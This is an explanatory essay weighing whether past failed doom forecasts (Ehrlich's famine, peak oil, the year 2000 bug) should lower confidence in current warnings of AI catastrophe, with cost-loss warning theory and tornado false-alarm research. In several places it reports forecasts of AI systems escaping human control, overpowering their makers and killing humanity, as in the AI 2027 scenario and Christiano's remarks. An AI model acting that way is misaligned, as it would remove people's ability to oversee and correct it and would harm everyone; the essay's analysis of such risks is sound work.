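# Do failed predictions of doom count against present forecasts of catastrophe?

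## What counts as a doom prediction, and the ways one can end

A doom prediction is a public forecast that some trend or technology will cause mass death, the collapse of societies or human extinction. Scientists, politicians and writers have made such forecasts about population growth, oil, pollution, computers and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Several of the best-known ones failed, and some people cite these failures as a reason to doubt present forecasts, especially those about AI. Others answer that some of the old dangers were real and people acted in time, or that past failures are weak evidence about a new danger.

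The dispute is decades old, but it reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned from Anthropic. In posts on X explaining his decision, he wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", that AI "could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that the people building it "earnestly believe" this (Huamani 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Associated Press).

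Two former colleagues backed him, Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone at ">10% within the next decade" and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that extinction or something about as bad could come in the next few years. Both men were talking about future systems. Hubinger rated the danger from existing models as "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*.

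Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with much the same complaint, his post drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference partly to a public that had already turned against data centers, and partly to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Since a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, the view count is not evidence for or against the warning.

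Within days, critics were comparing Coxon's warning to earlier predictions of doom. *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an Issues & Insights editorial of September 11, sets it beside a prediction it attributes to the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich in 1970, that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death over the next ten years. "Never happened", the editorial says. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), by the political scientist John Mueller, begins with the fear after the First World War that another war would wipe out European civilization. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, finds the same reasoning in AI forecasts as in Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* and in *The Limits to Growth*, a 1970s study built on a computer model of the world: some quantity grows exponentially, and if nobody stops it, everyone dies.

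Some critics do not argue from the track record. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball objects to how the AI industry has framed the question and considers the numbers irrelevant. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon calls the word "doom" "kind of silly". The word is loaded, but writers on both sides use it and no neutral alternative has caught on.

### What a forecaster has to commit to

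To score a doom prediction, you need to know how bad the harm would be, when it is predicted to happen by, how likely the forecaster thinks it is, and whether the forecast depends on what people do in the meantime. Few forecasters state all four.

Severity is often the vaguest part of a prediction. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans, which is clear enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Axios a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which leaves readers to guess what would qualify. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote of a "maybe 20%" chance that AI would end normal life for his readers within a year. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the passage at length. The 20% covers death and enslavement, but also "collateral damage" such as the outbreak of a major war. Although that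 forecast has a date and a number, people could still disagree in November 2027 about whether it had come true.

A forecast needs a deadline before it can fail. Ehrlich's ten years ran out in 1980. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has put the probability that AI extinguishes humanity at between one in five and one in three, but Pinker (2026) points out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander gave no date. So no year will ever arrive in which Alexander is plainly wrong. Pinker also discusses *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025. Its writers had 2027 as their single most likely year and somewhat later years as their medians. In the scenario, AI outstrips its makers in 2027, and the killing comes in mid-2030. If 2027 passes quietly, that will count against the writers' forecast of fast progress in AI, but it will be much weaker evidence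 about what a superintelligence would do once built.

A forecast of doom is hard to refute when it is stated as a low probability. Mueller mocks AI alarmists by remarking that if humanity is still here in ten years, they will be free to announce that they were "90 percent right". The arithmetic is correct. A 10% forecast of extinction makes survival by far the likeliest result, so survival can hardly refute it. Forecasters of ordinary events can test their probabilities over many cases. If a weather service gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, rain should fall on about ten of them. Human extinction can't be tested this way because it can happen only once. Outsiders can, however, check the nearer claims on which a forecast rests. For example, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects an AI able to match an AI lab's research staff to arrive in 2027. Some of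 the figures may also be less precise than they look. Axios reports that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

Coxon gave no probability. He wrote that AI "could" kill everyone and that its builders believe so. That is a statement about the builders' beliefs, and Hubinger and Marks promptly confirmed it. At the top of the Issues & Insights editorial, the line becomes "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade", with no mention of who believes it, though the editorial gives the fuller version further down. Small edits like this turn a warning into a prophecy, and people have had decades to make them to old forecasts.

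Some doom predictions are conditional. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that if "we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", he expects people to lose control of it for good, and that most of them could die. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 prediction is also conditional, since it gives everyone's death as the likely result of *building* a superhumanly smart AI. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) sets it beside Ehrlich's announcement that "the end will come" within 15 years, which, as quoted, has no condition. The Fox News summary of Coxon's warning, which appears in The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, adds a condition: AI systems could become able to take over the world "if development isn't slowed down".

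A conditional forecast is neither right nor wrong if its condition is never met. Issues & Insights also quotes a line it attributes to the climate activist Greta Thunberg in 2018, saying roughly that climate change will wipe out humanity unless people stop using fossil fuels within five years. The five years are the deadline for stopping, not for the extinction, so humanity's survival in 2023 has no bearing on the claim. But if the condition is loose enough, a forecaster can always find that somebody did something and take credit for preventing the catastrophe.

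### How a prediction can end

In the simplest ending, the forecast *came true*, meaning that the harm arrived at roughly the stated scale and by the stated time. A *missed warning* is a special case in which the people who could have acted on a correct warning ignored it until the harm occurred. Engineers and journalists warned for years that a strong hurricane could flood New Orleans, and Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005.

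When the deadline for a doom prediction passes without catastrophe, the prediction may have been a *false alarm* or the catastrophe may have been an *averted disaster*. In a false alarm, the danger would not have come about even if nobody had acted. One example is the ecologist Guy McPherson's forecast that humans would die out by 2026, since it is hard to think of anything anyone did that prevented it. In an averted disaster, the danger was real, and people prevented or reduced it. The two look identical from the outside because telling them apart requires knowing what would have happened if people hadn't acted, which nobody can observe.

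The year 2000 bug shows how hard it can be to tell whether a doom prediction was wrong or the disaster was prevented. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so 2000 would look like 1900. In January 1999 Michael Hyatt, who had written a book on the bug, expected something "between a brownout and a blackout", as quoted in Christianity Today's *The Coming Secular Apocalypse* (1999). A year later the power stayed on. Programmers around the world had spent years on repairs, and people still disagree about whether the repairs were the reason.

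A *self-defeating prediction* is a forecast that fails because it leads people to prevent what it foretells. For example, chemists warned about the ozone layer, and governments responded with a treaty. A disaster can also be averted without the forecast's help. Plant breeders were raising wheat yields well before Ehrlich's book appeared in 1968, so even if their work averted a famine, that would not make his prediction self-defeating.

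Other forecasts turn out *right in kind but wrong in size or date*, and scoring them leaves a good deal of room for the scorer's sympathies. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, by James Lewis of the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time. Covid-19 then caused roughly 7 million confirmed deaths over three years, and Lewis counts the forecast as a failure. That seems harsh, because the pandemic came almost at once and estimates of excess mortality at least double the confirmed count. A scorer who demanded the exact figure would call the forecast a miss, but a health minister would have been unwise to ignore it.

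Finally, a forecast may be *not yet due*. Coxon's decade ends with 2030 at the latest, and Hubinger's ends in 2036. Nobody can count either statement as a hit or a failure before its decade ends. A forecast with no deadline never comes due, which is a defect in the forecast and does not vindicate it.

### The usual list, and what to compare it with

The same few cases keep coming up in this argument. The outcomes below are brief summaries, and several of those summaries are disputed.

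| Case | The claim | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | Population will outrun food, and hundreds of millions will starve | 1968–1970 | No famine on that scale |
| Metals | Growing demand will use up known reserves of several metals within decades | 1972 | Miners found more |
| Peak oil | World oil output will soon peak and then fall for good | 1950s–2000s | Output kept growing |
| Global cooling | The Earth is cooling, and harvests may fail | 1970s | The Earth warmed |
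| Ozone layer | Gases in spray cans and refrigerators will destroy the layer that blocks ultraviolet light | 1974 | A treaty phased out the gases |
| Acid rain | Pollution from power stations will kill lakes and forests | 1970s–1980s | Emissions fell; the size of the danger is in dispute |
| Year 2000 bug | Computers will fail at the date change and take power and banking with them | 1990s | Few serious failures, after costly repairs |

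The seven cases differ in what they predicted. The famine forecasters predicted mass death. Most of those who warned about acid rain were worried about fish and trees, and only their more extreme statements would meet the definition of a doom prediction. Hardly anyone in the table forecast human extinction. Whether the list bears on a forecast like Hubinger's depends on whether the cases are similar enough to it, and there are standard terms for discussing that question.

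A life insurer pricing a one-year policy for a woman of forty can look up what happened to other women of forty. They are the *reference class*, the group of past cases with which one compares a new case. If one in a thousand of them died within the year, that is the *base rate*, the share of the class in which the event happened, and it makes a sensible first estimate of her risk. But the estimate depends on which class the insurer uses. If she smokes, the insurer should look at women of forty who smoke, and the estimate goes up. If she also flies gliders at weekends, the class that fits her best may contain too few people to give a useful estimate.

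Forecasts of catastrophe present the same choice of reference class, but with much poorer data. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI* repeats the critics' observation that the base rate for human extinction is zero, but concedes that this is only mild comfort because the past is a limited guide. One could instead compare Hubinger's estimate with all public forecasts of doom, or with engineers' safety warnings about their own products, and these classes would have very different records. The record also depends on where a class's boundaries are drawn. In 1999 Christianity Today distinguished the year 2000 warnings from those of preachers such as Harold Camping, who had calculated the date of Christ's return from Scripture. The definition used here excludes such prophecies because they do not rest on any trend or technology. Including them would make the list of failures much longer, but the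 added cases would resemble Hubinger's even less.

Lewis and Issues & Insights argue that the failures on the list should lower confidence in the next forecast of doom. Lewis would lower it to nothing, and he places AI at the end of "a series of panics, all of which have proven to be wrong". Their opponents reply that several of the dangers were real and that people removed them because somebody had raised the alarm, so the record is a reason to listen. A third view is that the record is weak evidence either way, and that one should judge each prediction on its own evidence.

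## The view that past failures should lower present forecasts

People who hold this view usually treat three arguments as one, though each could be right while the others are wrong. The first is that nearly all doom predictions have failed, so the next one probably will too. The second is that they fail for the same reasons each time, and those reasons apply to present forecasts. The third is that raising alarm brings attention and money, so people will do it whether or not there is any danger.

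### Induction from a long list

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear that technology would end civilization before 1918, even during the Industrial Revolution. Some nineteenth-century intellectuals worried that industrial society would collapse when coal ran out, but the public took little notice. After the First World War, the fear became widespread. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilization in the next war. People later feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted minerals, nuclear winter and global warming in turn, and now they fear AI.

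Mueller's essay contains the most confident forecasts. H. G. Wells announced that "the end of everything we call life is close at hand". In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, forecast a nuclear world war and added, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it." The Cold War then ended with hardly a shot fired, and people began to worry about Japan, China and terrorism instead. These two forecasts were unconditional, which makes them fairer tests than most. Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of *Reason* magazine, made a similar case against environmental forecasters in his 1993 book *Eco-Scam*, subtitled *The False Prophets of Ecological Apocalypse*.

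The natural reply is that this time is different. In *The Rage of the AI Guy* (2025), the essayist Freddie deBoer points out that everyone who ever predicted the end believed that too, and believed they were cleverer than those who had been wrong before. A forecaster's sense of having a better argument than Ehrlich had is therefore very weak evidence, because Ehrlich presumably felt the same about his own predecessors. A forecaster could still have a better argument, however.

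The induction works only if the list is a fair sample of warnings, and some of its entries are questionable as failures. Baldwin expected the next war to destroy cities from the air, and within about a decade bombers had burned London, Dresden and Tokyo. Landau-Taylor counts his forecast as a failure because civilization survived, and notes that the war killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War. That is a correct reading of Baldwin's words, but anyone who dismissed him in 1932 because earlier prophets had been wrong would have been unprepared for the deadliest war in history.

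It also matters why the predicted catastrophes didn't happen. Lewis scorns past panics, but he concedes in the CSIS commentary that nuclear war posed a real existential threat, which governments reduced by dismantling weapons. If he is right, a danger can be real for decades without causing a catastrophe, and the absence of one does not show that the people who worried were mistaken. Mueller has a similar difficulty. He quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial's claim that "human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If that explains the record, the record is reassuring about AI only to the extent that people will restrain AI, as many of those now issuing warnings are asking them to do.

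The choice of reference class also matters. DeBoer counts failed promises as well as failed threats. His favorite example is the Human Genome Project, which some futurists expected to end death but which had underwhelming results. His class is therefore something like "forecasts that a technology will transform human life", and by his own account it includes successes such as electric light and the car, which remade American towns within a quarter of a century. The base rate of technological transformation is well above zero, unlike that of human extinction. A forecast such as Hubinger's requires both transformation and extinction, so the list of failed apocalypses is relevant to only part of it.

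A list of famous failed predictions can't show how often warnings fail, because people compile such lists by looking for failures. To find out, someone would have to choose warnings by a rule that ignores how they turned out, then count how many failed.

### The same mistakes again

The argument that failed predictions share common causes is stronger than a simple count of failures, because readers can check the new forecast for the same errors. The usual ones are extrapolating exponential trends, assuming that technology stays fixed, and making no allowance for people adapting.

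Recht also objects to the computer models that make exponentials look authoritative. World3, the simulation behind *The Limits to Growth*, added charts and numbers to the kind of rough calculations Ehrlich had made, and Recht thinks *AI 2027* does the same for fears about machines. Pessimists Archive blames the failed forecasts on neglect of invention, since world population doubled after 1968 but agricultural efficiency tripled. Landau-Taylor's example of adaptation is industrial pollution, which engineers learned to deal with using air scrubbers, waste treatment and lined landfills. Governments were partly responsible for this adaptation, because most wealthy countries made such improvements compulsory in the 1970s.

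Landau-Taylor thinks the early, scholarly version of a doom scenario is usually sound within its assumptions, and that the error comes in moving from "possible in principle" to "soon". In 1950, for example, the physicist Leo Szilard drew attention to the cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread fallout that stays lethal for years. Enough of this fallout, spread over the whole Earth, would kill everyone outside a shelter. But weather spreads fallout unevenly, and nobody built the bombs. Landau-Taylor sees the same error in forecasts about AI. To simplify her 2020 analysis of when "transformative AI" might arrive, Ajeya Cotra assumed a path that she called "relatively unrealistic".

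Whether this argument works against AI forecasts depends on which step of the old forecasts failed. In Ehrlich's case, the population did keep growing, from 3.5 billion in 1968 to more than 8 billion now, but the growth did not lead to the mass starvation he predicted. A critic who wanted to refute AI forecasts in the same way would grant that AI will keep improving, and then show why very capable AI need not lead to catastrophe.

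In the case of AI, it was several prominent sceptics who assumed that technology would not improve, and their predictions have done badly. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, reviews Pinker's record. In 2022, when language models failed at problems such as adding one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that larger models would not get past such failures, but GPT-4 did. In 2023 he doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". An internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. DeBoer's 2025 claim that ChatGPT "literally cannot reason" has held up no better.

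Pinker has a better argument, and it concerns the right step. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he stands by the scepticism about AI doom he expressed in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He still finds most of the scenarios "preposterous", including one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. As Alexander quotes him, Pinker holds that intelligence is not a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. On his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and poor at others, and it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. If so, AI could become far better than people at mathematics without becoming able to overpower them.

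Alexander answers that abilities tend to rise together. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in either. He adds that progress will level off somewhere, but that nobody has a good reason to put the ceiling just below human ability. The correlation between abilities is decent evidence that these systems have a general ability, but better test scores don't show how far it could get without slow experiments in the physical world.

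Pinker's argument about intelligence, though, would be just as strong if nobody had ever forecast a famine. The same tends to be true of other arguments from common causes. Old failures can suggest where to look for the faulty step in a new forecast, but once a critic has found that step, he no longer needs them. Landau-Taylor more or less accepts this, since he recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits and not accepting an argument that lacks a critical step.

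One of Recht's claims weakens his own comparison with Ehrlich. He calls the AI scenarios "design documents, not forecasts", meaning that they describe what companies with trillions of dollars are trying to build. Nobody was spending trillions of dollars to cause the famine Ehrlich predicted. If Recht is right, the part of the forecast about what AI will be able to do is more likely to come true than Ehrlich's was. Recht seems to see this, because he ends by saying that people should be scared of the technologists' desires.

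### Why there might be alarm without danger

According to Lewis, a scary story draws a larger audience than a happy one, and companies and commentators have learned to use this. Pitcher (2026) writes in *AI alarmism is all too human* that whenever AI drops out of the news, somebody from the industry announces that it will kill us all, and that "it pays them" to keep such stories going.

Landau-Taylor argues that since the world wars, people in Western countries have expected technology to destroy them, and that there is always an audience for a new account of how. His explanation doesn't require anyone to be cynical. Careful researchers describe a possible scenario and list their assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists then repeat the scenario without the assumptions. The public loses interest in each predicted apocalypse after twenty or thirty years. Nobody has to admit a mistake,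 because the researchers only ever said the scenario was possible and the popularizers have moved on.

The commercial version of this view is the easiest to check, and it is the weakest. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or some similarly permanent loss of control, at 10% or higher. Dario Amodei was already debating the danger with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticize it, which could have cost him $2 million in equity. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared the field's highest prize for inventing deep learning, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Alexander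 overstates his case slightly by counting Geoffrey Hinton among the unaffiliated, since Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Still, it is hard to predict who in this group will be alarmed from who stands to profit.

This does not refute Landau-Taylor's version, because sincere people can share a mistaken mood. He thinks surveys like Grace's are worthless as forecasts because collecting guesses about an event of this kind tells you nothing about it. Pinker calls Alexander's own odds "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). They may be right. Grace's survey is good evidence that the worry is sincere and widespread, but much weaker evidence that it is correct.

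If the argument from supply succeeds completely, and alarm would be just as loud with no danger as with a serious one, it shows only that alarm is uninformative. A car alarm that goes off whenever a truck drives past is no evidence of thieves, but it doesn't make theft any less likely. The argument gives people a reason not to raise their estimate of the danger just because others are frightened. Lowering the estimate below where the other evidence puts it would require a reason to think that alarm is louder when things are safe, and none of these writers offers one.

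In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker also objects to what he calls the "drumbeat of doom" because he worries that constant warnings make people fatalistic. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of those who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that the outlook was so grim that they should concentrate on themselves and their loved ones. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes the passage and argues that the "drumbeat" phrase is misleading. People sometimes mistake Pinker's complaint for an argument that the forecasts are false. Even if he is right about the psychology, that is a reason to word warnings carefully and has no bearing on whether they are true.

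### Whether one's own time is likely to be exceptional

Another argument for doubt doesn't depend on past failures. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), DeBoer extends to time the astronomers' rule that humans should not assume they occupy a special place in the universe. If the human species lasts 300,000 years in all and a long life lasts 100, the chance that the most important period in history falls within a given lifetime is about 0.033%. DeBoer mistakenly gives 0.33%, so the correct figure strengthens his case. People also have an obvious motive to overrate their own era, since they live in it. He doesn't rule out special times, but he argues that believing in one takes extraordinary evidence.

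The calculation is only valid if important events are equally likely in every century, and Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024), argues that most of them are not. The closest humanity has come to destroying itself was probably in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false. Out of 300,000 years, that fell within deBoer's own lifetime. Nobody should find this surprising, because there were no missiles in the Stone Age. Alexander, loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, distinguishes three ways in which events might be spread out:

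| Events fall evenly across | Example | Share in a present-day lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | The largest asteroid strike | 0.03% |
| People | The greatest playwright | About 7% |
| Technological and economic progress | The most important invention | About 15% |

The 7% is the share of all humans ever born who are alive now. The 15% is Alexander's best guess from figures on economic growth and productivity, measured proportionally so that a doubling counts the same in a small economy as in a large one. He then doubles the 15% because there have been two major revolutions, the Agricultural and the Industrial, and gets roughly a 30% chance of another change as big within a lifetime.

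These numbers are rough. If growth is measured in dollars instead of proportions, about 66% of it falls within deBoer's lifetime, and two past revolutions are little evidence for estimating a rate. Alexander is least sure about the figure that matters most here, the chance of an apocalypse. He shows that deBoer's tiny number is wrong but cannot supply the right one. If the world ended tomorrow, 7% of everyone who ever lived would have been around to see it, so living at the end would not be a remarkable coincidence. But as Alexander admits, that is not the probability that the world *will* end in our lifetimes, because humanity may have millions of years to go.

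The philosopher William MacAskill makes an academic version of deBoer's argument in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*. He disputes the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim, which Parfit didn't argue for, that we live at the most important time in history. One of MacAskill's arguments, as *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* summarizes it, is that we should reason as though we were a random sample of all observers, which makes it very unlikely that we live at the most influential time. He defines a time's influence as how much good a person can do by spending resources then instead of investing them. Someone could accept this argument and still think the present century is dangerous, because a century can be dangerous without being the best time in history to spend resources.

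Evidence quickly overrides a starting estimate of this sort. Alexander writes that a random baby has about a 0.05% chance of being born in Los Angeles, but one who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should immediately discard that figure. One of deBoer's readers made a similar point in a comment on his essay, saying that the low rate of plane crashes is no comfort once a wing has come off.

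The dispute is therefore about what people can observe, and deBoer has offered to test it. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes deBoer's proposed wager with Alexander that the American economy will still be basically "normal" in February 2029. Zeshen, a user of the LessWrong forum who would side with deBoer on all but one of the terms, lists several of them. Unemployment must be no higher than 18%, total output must be no more than 35% above its level in February 2026, and no broad occupation may have lost half its jobs. These limits are generous to deBoer, who could win even during a severe slump, since the United States has not had 18% unemployment since the Great Depression. If he lost, that would be strong evidence against his belief that tomorrow will be more or less like today. If he won, it would count against the forecasters who expect very fast change, but Hubinger's decade would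 still have more than seven years left.

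## The view that past warnings are a reason to heed present ones

People who think past warnings are a reason to heed present ones accept that most of the commonly cited predictions of catastrophe didn't come true. In their view, people prevented some of the catastrophes by heeding warnings, and ignoring correct warnings has killed many people. They also argue that when a disaster would be far worse than the precautions against it, people should warn of it even if it probably won't happen, so sensible warnings will often turn out to be false.

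### Warnings that prevented what they foretold

The philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote about technology and duties to future generations, held that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes him as saying it would be deeply unjust to mock the alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly.

Suppose forecasters issue ten warnings, three of the dangers are real, and governments deal with all ten, so no catastrophe follows. A critic who counts only catastrophes would give the forecasters zero out of ten, the same score as if they had invented every danger. The more reliably people act on warnings, the worse the forecasters look. This method would count the chemists' warning about the ozone layer as a failure because governments agreed to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out the gases responsible.

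This is a good objection to the critics' count, but it doesn't show that warnings are reliable. The record is a reason to heed present warnings only if there is evidence of what would have happened had nobody acted. For the ozone layer, that evidence comes from measurements of the atmosphere, and for the year 2000 bug, from countries that made few repairs.

Even when nobody acts on a warning and no disaster follows, people may only have been lucky. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing for University College London's Warning Research Centre, Brenda Mackie compares heeding a warning to buying fire insurance, which isn't a mistake just because your house doesn't burn down.

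### Warnings that people ignored

In November 1985 the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz erupted, and the mudflows killed about 23,000 people, most of them in the town of Armero. A month earlier, geologists had circulated a map that showed Armero in the path of such flows, but officials were reluctant to order an evacuation that might prove unnecessary. In 1976 the French authorities had moved more than 70,000 people away from La Soufrière, a volcano on Guadeloupe, for months. The large eruption they feared never came, and although the mistake was expensive, the people could go home afterwards.

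Other warnings went unheeded for much longer. Doctors raised concerns about asbestos and leaded petrol decades before most governments restricted them.

People chose these cases knowing how they ended, which is also a weakness of the critics' list. Many people remember that engineers objected to launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 because cold weather might stiffen its rubber seals, but few remember the other parts that worried engineers and held. A list of ignored warnings can show the harm done by ignoring a correct one, but not how often warnings are correct.

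Air-raid alerts in Ukraine are better evidence, because researchers could study thousands of them without picking out the ones that proved right. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, tracked 17 million mobile devices around more than 3,000 alerts. They estimate that people avoided 35 to 45% of potential civilian casualties by responding. The response weakened as the war went on. They calculate that people could have avoided another 8 to 15% of the casualties in the later months if the response had stayed as strong as it was at the start.

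### What the mocked warnings got right

Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. In *The Doomers Were Right* (October 2025), the blogger algon33 replies that many of the people we now laugh at correctly predicted what would change. Coffee houses did become breeding grounds for revolution. Machines did put textile workers out of work. Socrates worried that writing would weaken people's memories, and few people today can recite an epic poem. The essay concedes that the warnings were "not wholly correct", because they left out benefits that algon33 thinks outweighed the losses. But weighing them that way is a modern judgment, and our ancestors might think our lives much poorer than theirs.

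One commenter objected that these examples are hand-picked too. Some opponents of gay marriage predicted that it would lead to legal bestiality, and some people feared that the game *Dungeons & Dragons* would lead children to Satanism, but neither happened. The commenter asked for data that nobody had selected to make a point.

The essay's examples are also about social change, not mass death. In several of them, including coffee, the predicted change happened and later generations came to like it, so coffee doesn't belong on a list of failed predictions of doom. But nobody could come to like human extinction, and removing coffee from the list does little to make Hubinger's forecast more credible.

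### Why most good alarms are false

Meteorologists have a simple rule for deciding when a warning is worth acting on. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *C* the cost of taking precautions, and *L* the loss they would prevent. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average, while taking precautions costs *C* whether or not the disaster comes. Precautions are therefore worth taking when *pL* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* > *C/L*.

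Suppose that precautions cost 1 and would prevent a loss of 100. Then *C/L* is 1%, and a warning of a 2% danger is worth acting on. Fifty such warnings will include one real disaster on average:

| | Ignore all 50 warnings | Act on all 50 warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of precautions | 0 | 50 |
| Loss from the one real disaster | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

Acting on every warning halves the total cost, even though 49 of the 50 were false alarms, which a critic could truthfully call a 98% failure rate. One disaster in fifty is also only an average. If each warning has an independent 2% chance of coming true, more than a third of all runs of fifty warnings will contain no disaster.

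*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. Answering an alarm costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 at $10 an hour, and losing three sheep at $200 each would cost them $600. So the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely, and as many as 90% of his alarms could be false. The villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

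Volcanologists have applied the same reasoning to real eruptions. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) ran old seismic records from several volcanoes through machine-learning models to estimate the effect of acting on the forecasts. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, they estimate that closing the trails at each alert would have cut the losses by about 90%, with 40 false alarms. At Whakaari in New Zealand, where 22 people died in 2019, they estimate a saving of more than 30% over the whole monitoring period. The Ontake figure is based on a single eruption, and the calculation assumes that officials would have acted in time. The savings can also take years to appear, because precautions cost more than they save during long quiet periods.

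In this rule, *L* is the loss that acting would prevent, which may be much less than the size of the disaster. If the precautions in the example prevented only a quarter of the damage, *L* would fall to 25 and the threshold would rise to 4%, so the 2% warning would no longer justify them. Precautions can also do harm. Fear of overpopulation, for example, helped to justify forced sterilizations in India in the 1970s. Such harm should be counted in *C*, but frightened people tend to leave it out.

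If extinction counts as an infinite loss, *C/L* is zero, and every precaution is justified, however expensive it is and however unlikely the danger. The same reasoning could support banning AI, or building it as fast as possible in case it someday stops a plague that would otherwise kill everyone. A finite but enormous *L* causes a milder problem. If *L* is a billion times *C*, the threshold is one in a billion, and nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion danger from one a thousand times less likely. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction, above 10%, is far higher than that. If it is right, very expensive precautions would be worthwhile even if extinction is not counted as an infinite loss, provided they worked. The argument therefore depends on whether his estimate is right.

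### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

The rule assumes that people will respond to the fiftieth alarm as readily as to the first. Roulston and Smith work out what happens if they don't. In their simplest model, forecasts of every probability are equally common, and the share of people who obey a warning equals the threshold for issuing one. If forecasters warn only when the probability of disaster is above 30%, 30% of people comply. When precautions cost almost nothing, the benefit of a threshold *t* is proportional to *t*(1 − *t*²), where 1 − *t*² is the share of disasters that come with a warning. The benefit is greatest when *t* is 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the basic rule would put the threshold near zero. Britain's Met Office was using a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

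According to this model, forecasters should sometimes not warn people about dangers that would be worth acting on. But Roulston and Smith chose the formula for its simplicity and say that the true relationship is poorly understood. In a second model, they made confident forecasts rare, as they are for extreme events. When people were also quick to lose patience, raising the threshold for issuing a warning cut costs by less than 5%.

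Most of the evidence on how people respond to false alarms comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no cry-wolf effect. But *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with more false alarms, after allowing for how strong and common the tornadoes were.

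Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a real warning. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter, though they didn't think they had more false alarms. About 65% of respondents rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern states and found no link between a county's false alarms and whether people took action. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because about 88% of warnings in the average respondent's county in the later surveys had been false, so few people in the sample had any experience of reliable ones.

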